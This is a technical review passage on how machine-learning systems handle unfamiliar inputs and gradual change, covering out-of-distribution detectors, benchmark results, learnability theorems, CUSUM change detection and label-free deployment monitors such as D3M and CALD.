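The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Lehman and colleagues reply by asking how a caveman could estimate the year in which someone would invent the graphics processor. Friedman's position works for events that a person can conceive of, even if the probabilities are rough. The reasoner in the coin example had good probabilities for every hypothesis it had conceived, but they did not protect it against one it had missed.

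The comparison with evolution is weaker than it first appears. People notice zebra mussels because they flourished, and seldom hear of the species that died in the ballast tanks. The lakes the mussels invaded may also have been much like their original freshwater habitat. More importantly, diversify-and-filter protects a lineage by letting many of its members die. That may suit a search for better designs in simulation, but a hospital can't try 100 varieties of sepsis alarm on patients and keep the safe ones, because patients could die from the faulty ones. The paper offers no experiment in which a machine-learning system that copies evolution copes better with unforeseen events, so its case for the remedy is much weaker than its criticism of present methods. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the criticism and proposes combining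 the two approaches, with ordinary optimisation for well-defined problems and open-ended search for new ones.

Some researchers have found ways to represent part of this uncertainty formally. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a set of possible environments without assigning a probability to each. In one test, it chooses between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown and possibly hostile process picks new values at every step. The agent pulls the second lever because it has the better worst case, a payout probability of 0.4. A formal system can therefore handle unknown probabilities, but someone had to supply the levers and the ranges, and the agent has no protection against a payout probability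 outside those ranges, such as 0.1.

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that reaches states it did not know existed. The agent gives each new state the average value of the states it already knows, then learns from experience. The researchers prove that its average loss per attempt, compared with the best possible behaviour, shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate. This answers the claim that reinforcement learning must exclude such states, but the proof needs favourable conditions. The agent can tell when a state is new, and it returns to a familiar starting point after every attempt, so no mistake is final. The proof also assumes a "homeland condition", under which unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known one. The condition does not limit how much worse they can be. On first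 reaching a new state, the agent takes the action with the highest average value across the states it knows. For example, if eating has had the best average result with familiar mushrooms, the agent will eat an unfamiliar one.

The success of large language models is perhaps the strongest objection to Lehman and colleagues' argument. These models handle many requests that nobody anticipated, even though their training rests on closed-world assumptions. The paper cites the ARC puzzles, designed to test whether a system can pick up unfamiliar skills, as a weakness of such models, but acknowledges that models had recently begun to do well on them. Models have improved greatly since then. Lehman and colleagues also grant that the training text includes human reasoning and even discussions of Knightian uncertainty, which might help a model handle it. They doubt that this is enough, because a model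 can reason just as fluently while ignoring what it doesn't know.

A stock-prediction program with no entry for a closed mill can't consider one. A language model can list a dozen reasons why flour might not arrive, because its training text covers bankruptcies, strikes, floods and fires. Any such list will still miss some future events. But with the ordinary changes that disrupt a shop or a hospital, a language model is more likely to fail by not raising a possibility that it could easily have described.

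## How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work and where they fail

A detector only has to recognise that an input is unlike those the system learned from, so that a person or a fallback can take over. It can do this without identifying the possibility that the system has missed. Current detectors often work well when unfamiliar inputs look very different from familiar ones, but they miss many that look similar. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, nearly all the alarms are false.

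### From input to alarm

Most detectors leave the neural network unchanged and add a short calculation. The detector combines some of the numbers the network computes for an input into one score, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold by scoring familiar examples that they kept out of training and picking the value at which 95% of them raise no alarm. The detector will therefore flag about 5% of familiar inputs.

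Three kinds of score are common. In the formulas, f_1 to f_K are the network's scores for its K classes.

- Highest class probability is the confidence that the network already reports, the largest value of e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)). A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Energy is T log(e^(f_1/T) + … + e^(f_K/T)), where T is a constant that engineers choose, such as 1. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
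- Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the list of numbers z that it computes just before the class scores. Engineers record the average list μ_c for each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The score is the smallest value, over all classes, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c). A high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Some detectors instead measure the distance to the nearest individual training examples.

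Energy retains information that is lost when softmax converts class scores to probabilities. With T = 1, the energy is 5.07 for class scores of 5, 2 and 1 and −94.93 for scores of −95, −98 and −99, but softmax gives both sets the same probabilities.

These scores can conflict, for example in the sorter of lemons (average 120 grams) and oranges (180 grams), which uses only weight. Suppose its class scores are x for orange and −x for lemon, where x is again the fruit's weight above the 150-gram midpoint, measured in standard deviations of 30 grams.

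| Fruit | Highest class probability | Energy | Standard deviations from nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, 180 g | 88.1% | 1.13 | 0 |
| Orange, 150 g | 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Grapefruit, 450 g | above 99.9999% | 10.00 | 9 |
| Apple, 180 g | 88.1% | 1.13 | 0 |

The grapefruit seems the most familiar of the four by probability and energy, and only its distance shows that it is unusual. The smaller orange seems the least familiar by those two scores, though nothing about it is unusual. No score identifies the apple as unfamiliar, because it weighs the same as an average orange and the sorter measures only weight. A distance threshold of 1.65 standard deviations would pass 95% of the lemons and oranges, and would flag any fruit lighter than about 71 grams or heavier than about 229 grams.

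### Results on near and far inputs

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate" because researchers count an accepted unfamiliar input as a false positive. It measures how often the detector misses unfamiliar inputs, so lower is better.

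*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers trained to recognize the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives results for ResNet-50 and the newer EVA02-L, which has about 12 times as many parameters and was trained on many more images.

| Unfamiliar pictures | ResNet-50, miss rate | EVA02-L, miss rate | EVA02-L, AUROC |
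|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 31.4% | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 44.9% | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Hand-checked new categories (NINCO) | 59.4% | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Closely related categories (SSB-hard) | 73.1% | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Strays from ImageNet itself (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 80.2% | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The plants and the varied photographs count as far from the training data, and the other sets as near. A detector can have an AUROC above 90% and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. EVA02-L scored 92.7% on SSB-hard but missed a third of the pictures. The newer network did much better on everything except the last set, 655 photographs that ImageNet's makers had put in the wrong category. One, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small fish. Two people compared each candidate with the most similar categories, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Because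 the set contains only pictures that people had already mislabeled, it is harder than most of what a classifier would meet in use.

Each figure in the table comes from the best of the 21 detectors on that set, so engineers who must choose a detector beforehand would usually get worse results. On the ImageNet strays, EVA02-L's miss rate ranged from 65.0% to 87.2% depending on the detector. The best kind of score also varies. Versions of Mahalanobis distance were best on the strays for six of the eight networks, but in *Mining the Shadows* (2026), plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 62% on near pictures, against 83% for highest class probability. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a score that had an average miss rate of 39% on one network, against 58% for highest class probability, but still missed 70% of SSB-hard.

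Some apparent misses are mistakes in the benchmarks. A picture in a set of "unfamiliar" photographs may show one of the 1,000 known categories, and a detector that correctly accepts it is scored as having missed it. The NINCO researchers checked samples of 11 popular sets by hand and removed such pictures. EVA02-L's average miss rate was 12.2% on these cleaned samples, compared with 22.6% on the full sets.

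Another type of detector compares a picture with written labels, using a network that learned to match images with text. For these detectors, the gap in miss rates between far and near inputs is even wider. The one in *TINS* (2026) missed 0.2% of the far pictures (iNaturalist) but 62% of the near ones (SSB-hard), and the one in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 0.4% and 70%.

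Rozumnyi and colleagues found one reason for this gap. Their detectors of this type also had a list of names for things outside the 1,000 categories, and flagged a picture if it matched those names better than the category names. With names from a general dictionary database, eight networks missed an average of 74.6% of the ImageNet strays. The average fell to 58.6% when a language model listed 20 look-alikes for each known category, and to 13.8% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the objects in the strays. The networks could tell most of these objects from the known categories, but only when the list included the correct names. No real user could supply such a list, since it requires knowing in advance what will turn up.

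### One unfamiliar input in 10,000

Unlike AUROC and the miss rate, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, as with the hospital alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 50,090 alarms are correct, or about one in 527.

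This detector is excellent by the usual measures. Its AUROC is 99% if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Engineers could move the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but they would miss more unfamiliar inputs. Under the same assumption, if half of the alarms were right, the detector would catch at most about 21% of the unfamiliar inputs.

Whether so many false alarms matter depends on how disruptive each one is. A laboratory might be willing to run a cheap second test on 5% of its samples, but a driver who had to take over a car 527 times for each real need would probably stop responding.

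A larger share of alarms is correct when the context changes so much that unfamiliar inputs become common. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, the same detector raises 950 correct alarms and 450 false ones per 10,000 inputs, so 68% of its alarms are correct. The share of inputs it flags also rises from 5% to 14%. Someone counting the alarms could notice that rise even if no single alarm was convincing.

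### What a detector has to assume

Engineers build most detectors using only familiar inputs, yet the detectors must flag inputs that nobody has collected. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible. Its theory pairs a familiar source, which produces the training data, with an unfamiliar source, which appears only in use. Detection is learnable for a collection of such pairs if a single method gets ever closer to the best available rule for every pair as the training data grow, whatever share of the inputs is unfamiliar.

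They proved that no method can do this if any two sources are possible, because the sources may overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either one. For example, some oranges and some grapefruit might both weigh 250 grams. The packing plant should accept a 250-gram fruit as an orange if grapefruit are rare and reject it if they are common. The training data contain no grapefruit, so the plant can't use the data to decide which rule is better. The loan applications before and after the collapse of tourism were an extreme case, because they overlapped completely.

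Fang and colleagues also proved that even if no input can come from both sources, detection is not learnable with rules of limited flexibility, such as neural networks of a fixed size, when there are infinitely many possible inputs. A large enough network can succeed if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures even at the small size used in CIFAR-10, so the guarantee has little practical value.

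*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) went further by allowing rules of any flexibility and letting the method determine when it had enough examples. Even then, assuming that the sources never produce the same input was not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture from earlier work by Fang and colleagues.

Suppose a familiar source can send any number between 0 and 1 except one forbidden number, which an unfamiliar source always sends. A million training examples from the familiar source rule out a million numbers, but infinitely many could still be the forbidden one. If a detector accepts numbers it hasn't seen, it will almost certainly accept the forbidden one every time, and if it rejects them, it will reject nearly every familiar input. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if half of the inputs are unfamiliar,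 no method can keep its expected error below 25% for every pair of non-overlapping sources.

Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will raise fewer false alarms as training examples cover more of the familiar region.

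Engineers can predict how many examples this will take only if the familiar inputs also stay within a known range. Even then, the number may be enormous. If an input is a single measurement from 0 to 100 and the gap is 1, one example in each of 100 short intervals is enough. With ten such measurements, more than 10^20 small regions each need an example in the worst case.

Smoothness can take the place of a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri use a condition called Hölder continuity, which limits how sharply the density of inputs, p, can change between two points:

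|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ

Here C and γ are constants that the engineers must know. If the familiar source is smooth in this sense and the two sources never produce the same input, the density of familiar inputs is zero wherever unfamiliar ones can occur and rises only gradually from there. Few familiar inputs then lie close to unfamiliar ones, so a detector can reject the sparse edges while losing few familiar inputs. If the unfamiliar source is the smooth one instead, few unfamiliar inputs lie close to familiar ones, so a detector that accepts only small balls around the training examples will let in few unfamiliar inputs.

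| Assumption about the two sources | Is detection learnable? | What it means for a real system |
|---|---|---|
| They may be any sources at all | No | Some unfamiliar inputs may look exactly like familiar ones |
| They never produce the same input | No | The system records something that always differs, however slightly |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Someone knows how different the unfamiliar inputs will be before any arrive |
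| They never produce the same input, and one of them is smooth with known constants | Yes | Borderline cases of one kind are rare, and someone knows how rare |

Training data alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions. Workers at the packing plant can weigh a million lemons and oranges without learning how close in weight the next kind of fruit will be. If they expect grapefruit, they can weigh some and measure the difference, but that doesn't tell them how much a fruit they don't expect will weigh.

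Detectors may still work despite these theorems, which concern methods that must work for every pair of sources in a large collection. A particular system may only ever encounter easy pairs. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors work reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data may have helpful properties. But the theorems rule out a detector that works for every possible change, no matter how much data it has or how large its network is. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations.

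### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores measure something other than what engineers want to know. Highest class probability and energy reflect how well the input fits one of the known classes. Distance reflects whether the features are unusual. The engineers want the odds that the input came from a different source, and by Bayes's rule these are

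(π / (1 − π)) × (p_out(x) / p_in(x))

where π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and p_in(x) and p_out(x) are the probabilities of the input under the familiar and unfamiliar sources. The training data contain information about p_in but none about π or p_out.

One criticism of distance-based detectors is that a network may never learn the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input. In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was shown dogs. It hadn't needed to learn how cats differ from dogs to tell cats from trucks, and its features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

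Even when the useful features exist, a detector may be unable to identify them. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures themselves to select the best combinations of features for Mahalanobis distance, which gave it an unrealistic advantage. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a selection that helped with one set of unfamiliar pictures made the detector worse on others, so engineers can't choose features once and rely on them for all unfamiliar inputs.

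Scores based on class probabilities can confuse ambiguous familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, so a network appropriately spreads its probability across several labels. In a test of how well the scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks can also assign high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same high confidence it had for real trucks. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures, highest class probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

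That average overstates the problem for the best current systems. One of the three sets, ImageNet-OOD, contains objects from outside the 1,000 categories, and Rozumnyi and colleagues report that EVA02-L with its best detector missed only 18.8% of it. But part of that improvement may arise because the pictures were not entirely new to EVA02-L. They come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21k, which EVA02-L had trained on before specialising in the 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues observed a jump in AUROC for other networks that had also trained on ImageNet-21k.

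Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies. Larger networks trained on more data learn more of the useful features, but slowly. To estimate the best possible result, the researchers trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although no real detector could have the unfamiliar ones in advance. With features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because the classifier could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups and a more flexible one might separate them better. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse than this classifier, so they were not using all the information in the features.

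Outlier exposure adds unrelated pictures to a network's training and teaches it to give every class equal probability for them. It improved detection on most of the test sets but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy at its main task, classification, by more than 10% on pictures of familiar objects that were blurred, noisy or from other collections. A hospital that used this method might get more warnings about strange scans but worse diagnoses on scans from a slightly different machine.

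Adding a class for "anything else" works only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither known class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines. Another method compares the outputs of several copies of a network. These outputs become more similar as familiar data accumulate, and they may become more similar for unfamiliar inputs too, which would make those inputs harder to detect.

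These experiments show that the scores are substitutes for the quantity engineers want, but a substitute can be good enough. For example, weight doesn't define a grapefruit, but sorting by weight can keep large grapefruit out of a crate of oranges. The dog experiment used a network with three classes, which could be trained without learning much about animals, whereas a network with a thousand classes has to learn far more distinctions. The argument against relying on a detector is therefore strongest when unfamiliar inputs closely resemble known ones.

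### What good benchmark results leave out

Detectors can help a system when unfamiliar inputs look very different from its training data. On such images, detectors have had miss rates of 1% and 6%. Detection also improved from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L. But some published results depend on information that real users would not have.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) studies detectors that engineers fit using examples of unfamiliar pictures. The usual check splits a set of these pictures in two, fits the detector on one half and tests it on the other. This catches a detector that has memorised individual pictures, but not one that has learned to recognise the set they came from. Lee and Kang therefore also fitted each detector on several sets and tested it on a different one.

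For ImageNet, a linear detector that used all the features had an AUROC of 98.9% under the usual check and 91.7% on a new set. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, the figures were 94.5% and 74.7%. A score that used no unfamiliar pictures reached 80.8% on the new CIFAR-100 set, so fitting had made the detector worse at recognising anything new. Choosing only a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this problem.

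Most benchmarks also treat every unfamiliar category as something to flag and barely test how detectors handle familiar objects that look different. A cartoon of a dog looks unlike a photograph of one, but if the classifier still recognises the dog, an alarm wastes the user's time. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses a harder, "full-spectrum" test that adds altered versions of known categories and counts them as familiar. This test is closer to what users need, because alarms are meant to prevent wrong answers.

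In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave sentences from image captions to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Detectors that used the model's class scores failed to flag at least 95% of these sentences as unfamiliar. But a miss rate for unfamiliar inputs doesn't measure how many wrong answers got through, and many of these misses may have been harmless because the model's three possible answers still applied to the sentences.

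These benchmarks also omit inputs that look familiar but now have a different right answer, such as the waiters' loan applications after tourism collapsed.

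## How long it takes to notice a change over time

A detector checks each input on its own, so it can miss a change that makes every input only slightly unusual. A monitor can catch such a change by combining many observations. One shopper who can't find flour means little, but twenty in a morning suggest that something has changed. Collecting those observations takes time, and the system keeps applying its old rule until the monitor raises an alarm.

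### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose shoppers usually find 93% of the items that an app lists as in stock. The daily figure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the engineers want to know quickly if the average has dropped to 91%. The simplest approach is to set an alarm for any day when the figure falls far below average. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, traces this idea to the control charts that Walter Shewhart described in 1931. But a day at 91% is only one standard deviation below the old average, so many such days could pass without an alarm.

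In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which adds up the evidence from day to day:

1. Start a running total, S, at zero.
2. Each day, calculate s = ln(p₁(y)/p₀(y)). Here y is the day's figure, p₀(y) is its probability under the old average and p₁(y) is its probability under the new one. A positive s favours the new average. In this example, the formula simplifies to s = (92 − y)/2.
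3. Add s to the total. If the result is negative, set the total back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, such as 4.

In the run below, the average drops to 91% on day 5.

| Day | Items found | s | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 95% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 92% | 0 | 1.0 |
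| 7 | 89% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 91% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 92% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.0 | 4.0 (alarm) |

No single day here stands out, because the shop would have a day at 89% or below about once every six weeks even with nothing wrong. With a threshold of 4, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 340 days and takes eight days on average to detect the drop.

Page's main idea was the reset to zero, which prevents a long good record from delaying detection of a new problem. While the average is 93%, s averages −0.5 a day, so without the reset the total would be around −50 after 100 good days. After the drop, s averages +0.5, and the total would need another 100 days to climb back to zero.

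### The shortest possible delay

After a change, the average value of s is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. This is the average evidence each observation provides that the new distribution has replaced the old one. If the average of a bell curve moves by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. If the change does not affect the distribution of the observations, D is zero.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, found how short the delay can be. Let γ be the average number of observations between false alarms. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest achievable delay is about

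ln γ / D

Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, whenever the change occurs and whatever the earlier observations were. CUSUM reaches this limit. Itkin (2026) explains in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* that a monitor must accumulate about ln γ of evidence to keep false alarms that rare, and each observation supplies D on average. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no method does better on Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are more common, provided the distributions before and after the change are known.

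The table applies the formula to a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 observations, for which ln γ is 9.2. The formula describes the limit as false alarms become rarer, so it overstates the delay here, especially for the small shift. The last two columns give closer estimates of the delay for a CUSUM chart tuned to the shift and for an alarm that tests each observation separately.

| Shift in the average | D | ln γ / D | Tuned CUSUM | Single-observation alarm |
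|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 18 | about 15 | about 300 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 | 1,840 | about 600 | about 6,800 |
| None in the observed data | 0 | no limit | never | never |

"Never" in the last row means that the alarm sounds no more often after the change than before it, which follows from the proof about changes that leave no trace.

If a change does show up in the data, engineers can usually shorten the delay by measuring more, although they can't reduce it to zero. If the same drop affects four similar shops whose daily figures vary independently, combining them multiplies D by four and cuts the formula's delay in days to a quarter. Making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. Going from one in 10,000 observations to one in a million raises the formula's delay from 18 observations to only 28. Small changes take much longer to detect, because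 halving the shift quadruples the delay.

Real monitors can take much longer than the formula predicts. Itkin studied language models that begin to invent facts partway through an answer, using 33 measurements of each token (a word or part of a word). At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula predicted a delay of 1.3 tokens. A neural network that learned to accumulate evidence caught fewer than a third of the invented passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those, about the length of the average invented passage. Since answers averaged about 120 tokens, even this performance came with roughly one false alarm per answer. Itkin attributes most of the gap in delay to the network's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements. The 1.3-token figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that the measurements follow independent bell curves, and Itkin found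 that a CUSUM built on that assumption performed badly.

### When nobody knows what the change will be

Tuning the shop's CUSUM chart requires knowing in advance how far the average will fall. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of course slides, says that a chart tuned to small shifts is slow to detect large ones, and a chart tuned to large shifts is slow to detect small ones. At one false alarm per 10,000 observations, a chart tuned to a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 42 observations to detect a shift of 1, compared with 15 for a chart tuned correctly. The opposite mistake adds a longer delay, since a chart tuned to a shift of 1 takes about 2,800 observations to detect a shift of 0.1, compared with 600 for a chart tuned correctly.

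*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes a method for when the new distribution is unknown but belongs to a known family, such as bell curves with different averages. At each step, the monitor uses the member of the family that best fits the recent data. As false alarms become rare, this method comes close to the shortest possible delay, and it does not require the size of the change in advance. Lorden and Moshe Pollak later developed versions that estimate the new distribution from earlier observations and need less computing.

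Engineers can also run many charts at once, each tuned to a different change. With 100 charts, each can raise about one false alarm per million observations if the total is to stay at one per 10,000. By the formula, this increases the delay for a shift of 1 only from 18 observations to 28.

But someone still has to list the kinds of change, and a change outside the list may produce little evidence for anything on it. The reasoner with the bent coin has the same weakness. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than 2,700 experimental configurations in which no monitor was best for all types and speeds of change.

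### Slow drift and moving baselines

A slow change gives little evidence at first, and the common practice of comparing each day with a recent period can hide it completely. Suppose the share of items found falls by 0.01 percentage points a day. After a year it is 3.65 points lower, nearly two standard deviations, and a chart that still uses the original 93% as its baseline would have raised an alarm. But if the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, it falls along with the daily figure, and the gap between them stays at about 0.16 points however far the share falls. That gap is less than a tenth of the ordinary daily variation.

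A moving baseline also absorbs small sudden changes. A tuned CUSUM would need about 600 days to detect a drop of 0.2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. But after 30 days the baseline consists entirely of days after the drop, so there is no difference left to detect.

Engineers have good reason to update baselines. Shopping habits change with the seasons, so a monitor that compared December with July would raise alarms every winter, much as the fixed 2008 baseline in Solozobov's loan data raised them every year. One compromise is to use two baselines, a recent one to detect sudden faults and a fixed one to detect slow decline.

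Solozobov also describes a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild input shifts but is designed to raise an alarm quickly for harmful ones. Such a method needs a criterion for mild shifts, which is hard to set because a slow, harmful drift can consist entirely of mild steps.

### Late and missing outcomes

The shop learns the same evening which items its shoppers found. When outcomes arrive later, the wait adds to the detection delay. *What Changed?* (2026) tested a monitor that uses correct answers to detect concept shift. Delaying the answers by 1,000 or 2,000 samples delayed the alarm by exactly the same amount. The monitor still detected changes in the inputs as promptly as before, because that part needed no answers.

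*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 78% to below 70%. None of the monitors that worked without correct answers gave a reliable signal. A monitor that tracked precision raised an alarm soon after the decline began when the correct answers arrived immediately, and several steps later when they arrived after a week. With a month's delay, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended at about 33 days, though one might have followed soon afterwards. The paper describes a one-year delay as more realistic for mental-health outcomes.

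Missing outcomes can also distort a monitor's results. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that common monitors calculate their statistics only from cases whose outcomes people have confirmed. The result is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the outcome, but otherwise it is biased. For example, a lender may learn of a default within three months but wait years to confirm that a borrower has repaid in full. If it counts only settled loans, recent borrowers will look much worse than they are, and the monitor may raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

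Because outcomes are slow to arrive, many engineers monitor the inputs instead. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that input-based measures correlate only weakly with actual performance loss. They can also trigger alarms about harmless changes.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

Some newer monitors are designed to separate harmful changes from harmless ones without using correct answers. Mougan Navarro's thesis on monitoring without labels proposes comparing how much each input contributes to the model's predictions now with how much it contributed during training. If an input doesn't affect the predictions, a change in it should not trigger an alarm.

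Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe another approach, called D3M. It makes use of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, in which the same training data support many different models. If these models agree on new inputs, the one in use is probably still reliable there, and if they disagree, it may be wrong. D3M works in three stages:

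1. Engineers train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. Drawing from this range gives thousands of sets of plausible answers.
2. They take 1,000 batches of familiar inputs that they kept out of training. For each batch, they record the largest share of answers on which any of the plausible sets differs from the main model.
3. In use, they repeat the calculation on each batch of new inputs. An alarm sounds if the disagreement is greater than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

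The researchers tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, new photographs of familiar kinds of object, and microscope slides of tissue from a different hospital. The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm.

| Inputs per batch | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
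| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 200 inputs, D3M detected nearly every change. With smaller batches, its results varied widely between runs. For 50 heart patients, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points. Detectron, an older method, had higher detection rates with 50 inputs (82% for the heart patients and 83% for the photographs), but it has to keep the original training data and retrain models while the system is in use.

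These rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings for each test partly by how well those settings detected the change, which a hospital can't do for a change that hasn't happened yet. The researchers also counted only runs in which false alarms stayed below 10% of familiar batches. A hospital could apply the same check before using the monitor, but at a rate just under 10%, testing one batch a day would still produce a false alarm about every ten days.

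D3M also did well on records of more than 200,000 hospital patients, where the task was to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier records lost little or no accuracy from 2018 to 2021, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. A model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 lost accuracy when patients over 85 were added, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

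The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for any given input stays the same, so it does not cover the kind of concept shift that followed the collapse of tourism. The theory also concerns an idealised version of D3M that can search every sufficiently accurate model for the one that disagrees most with the main model. Even this version can fail if the accurate models already disagree as much on familiar inputs as on new ones. It then detects a harmful change hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however many inputs it receives. A more accurate main model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives match its accuracy.

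### Monitors from 2026

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted the idea to a newer kind of model, which takes a table of labelled examples along with the new cases and makes predictions without further training. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its answers on the new batch while staying correct on some familiar labelled examples. If the new batch is also familiar, these two aims conflict, and the error on the labelled examples stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the model can usually do both, so an unusually low error on the labelled examples triggers the alarm.

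The researchers tested CALD with two such models on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 inputs. Seven of the datasets involved a harmful change. With the better of the two models for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the changed batches in six of these and 71% in the seventh. In the seven harmless cases, it correctly raised no alarm at least 92% of the time in four and 76% in a fifth, but it raised false alarms at least 92% of the time in the other two. Most of the 15 methods it was compared with still did worse. In one harmless case, the model's accuracy had risen by 9 percentage points, and 12 of the other methods raised an alarm almost every time, while CALD did not.

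Some false alarms are unavoidable for a monitor of this type because it responds to changes across all the inputs, while the harm depends only on whether more inputs now fall where the model makes mistakes. CALD also excludes concept shift and pure prevalence shift from its scope.

A few correct answers can remove the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents PPRM, a method that combines a small number of correct answers with guesses from a second model. PPRM uses the guesses to estimate the error rate on many unlabelled inputs, then measures how much the guesses distort the estimate on labelled inputs and corrects for it. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, and the method can limit the chance of a false alarm without assuming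 anything about how the world has changed.

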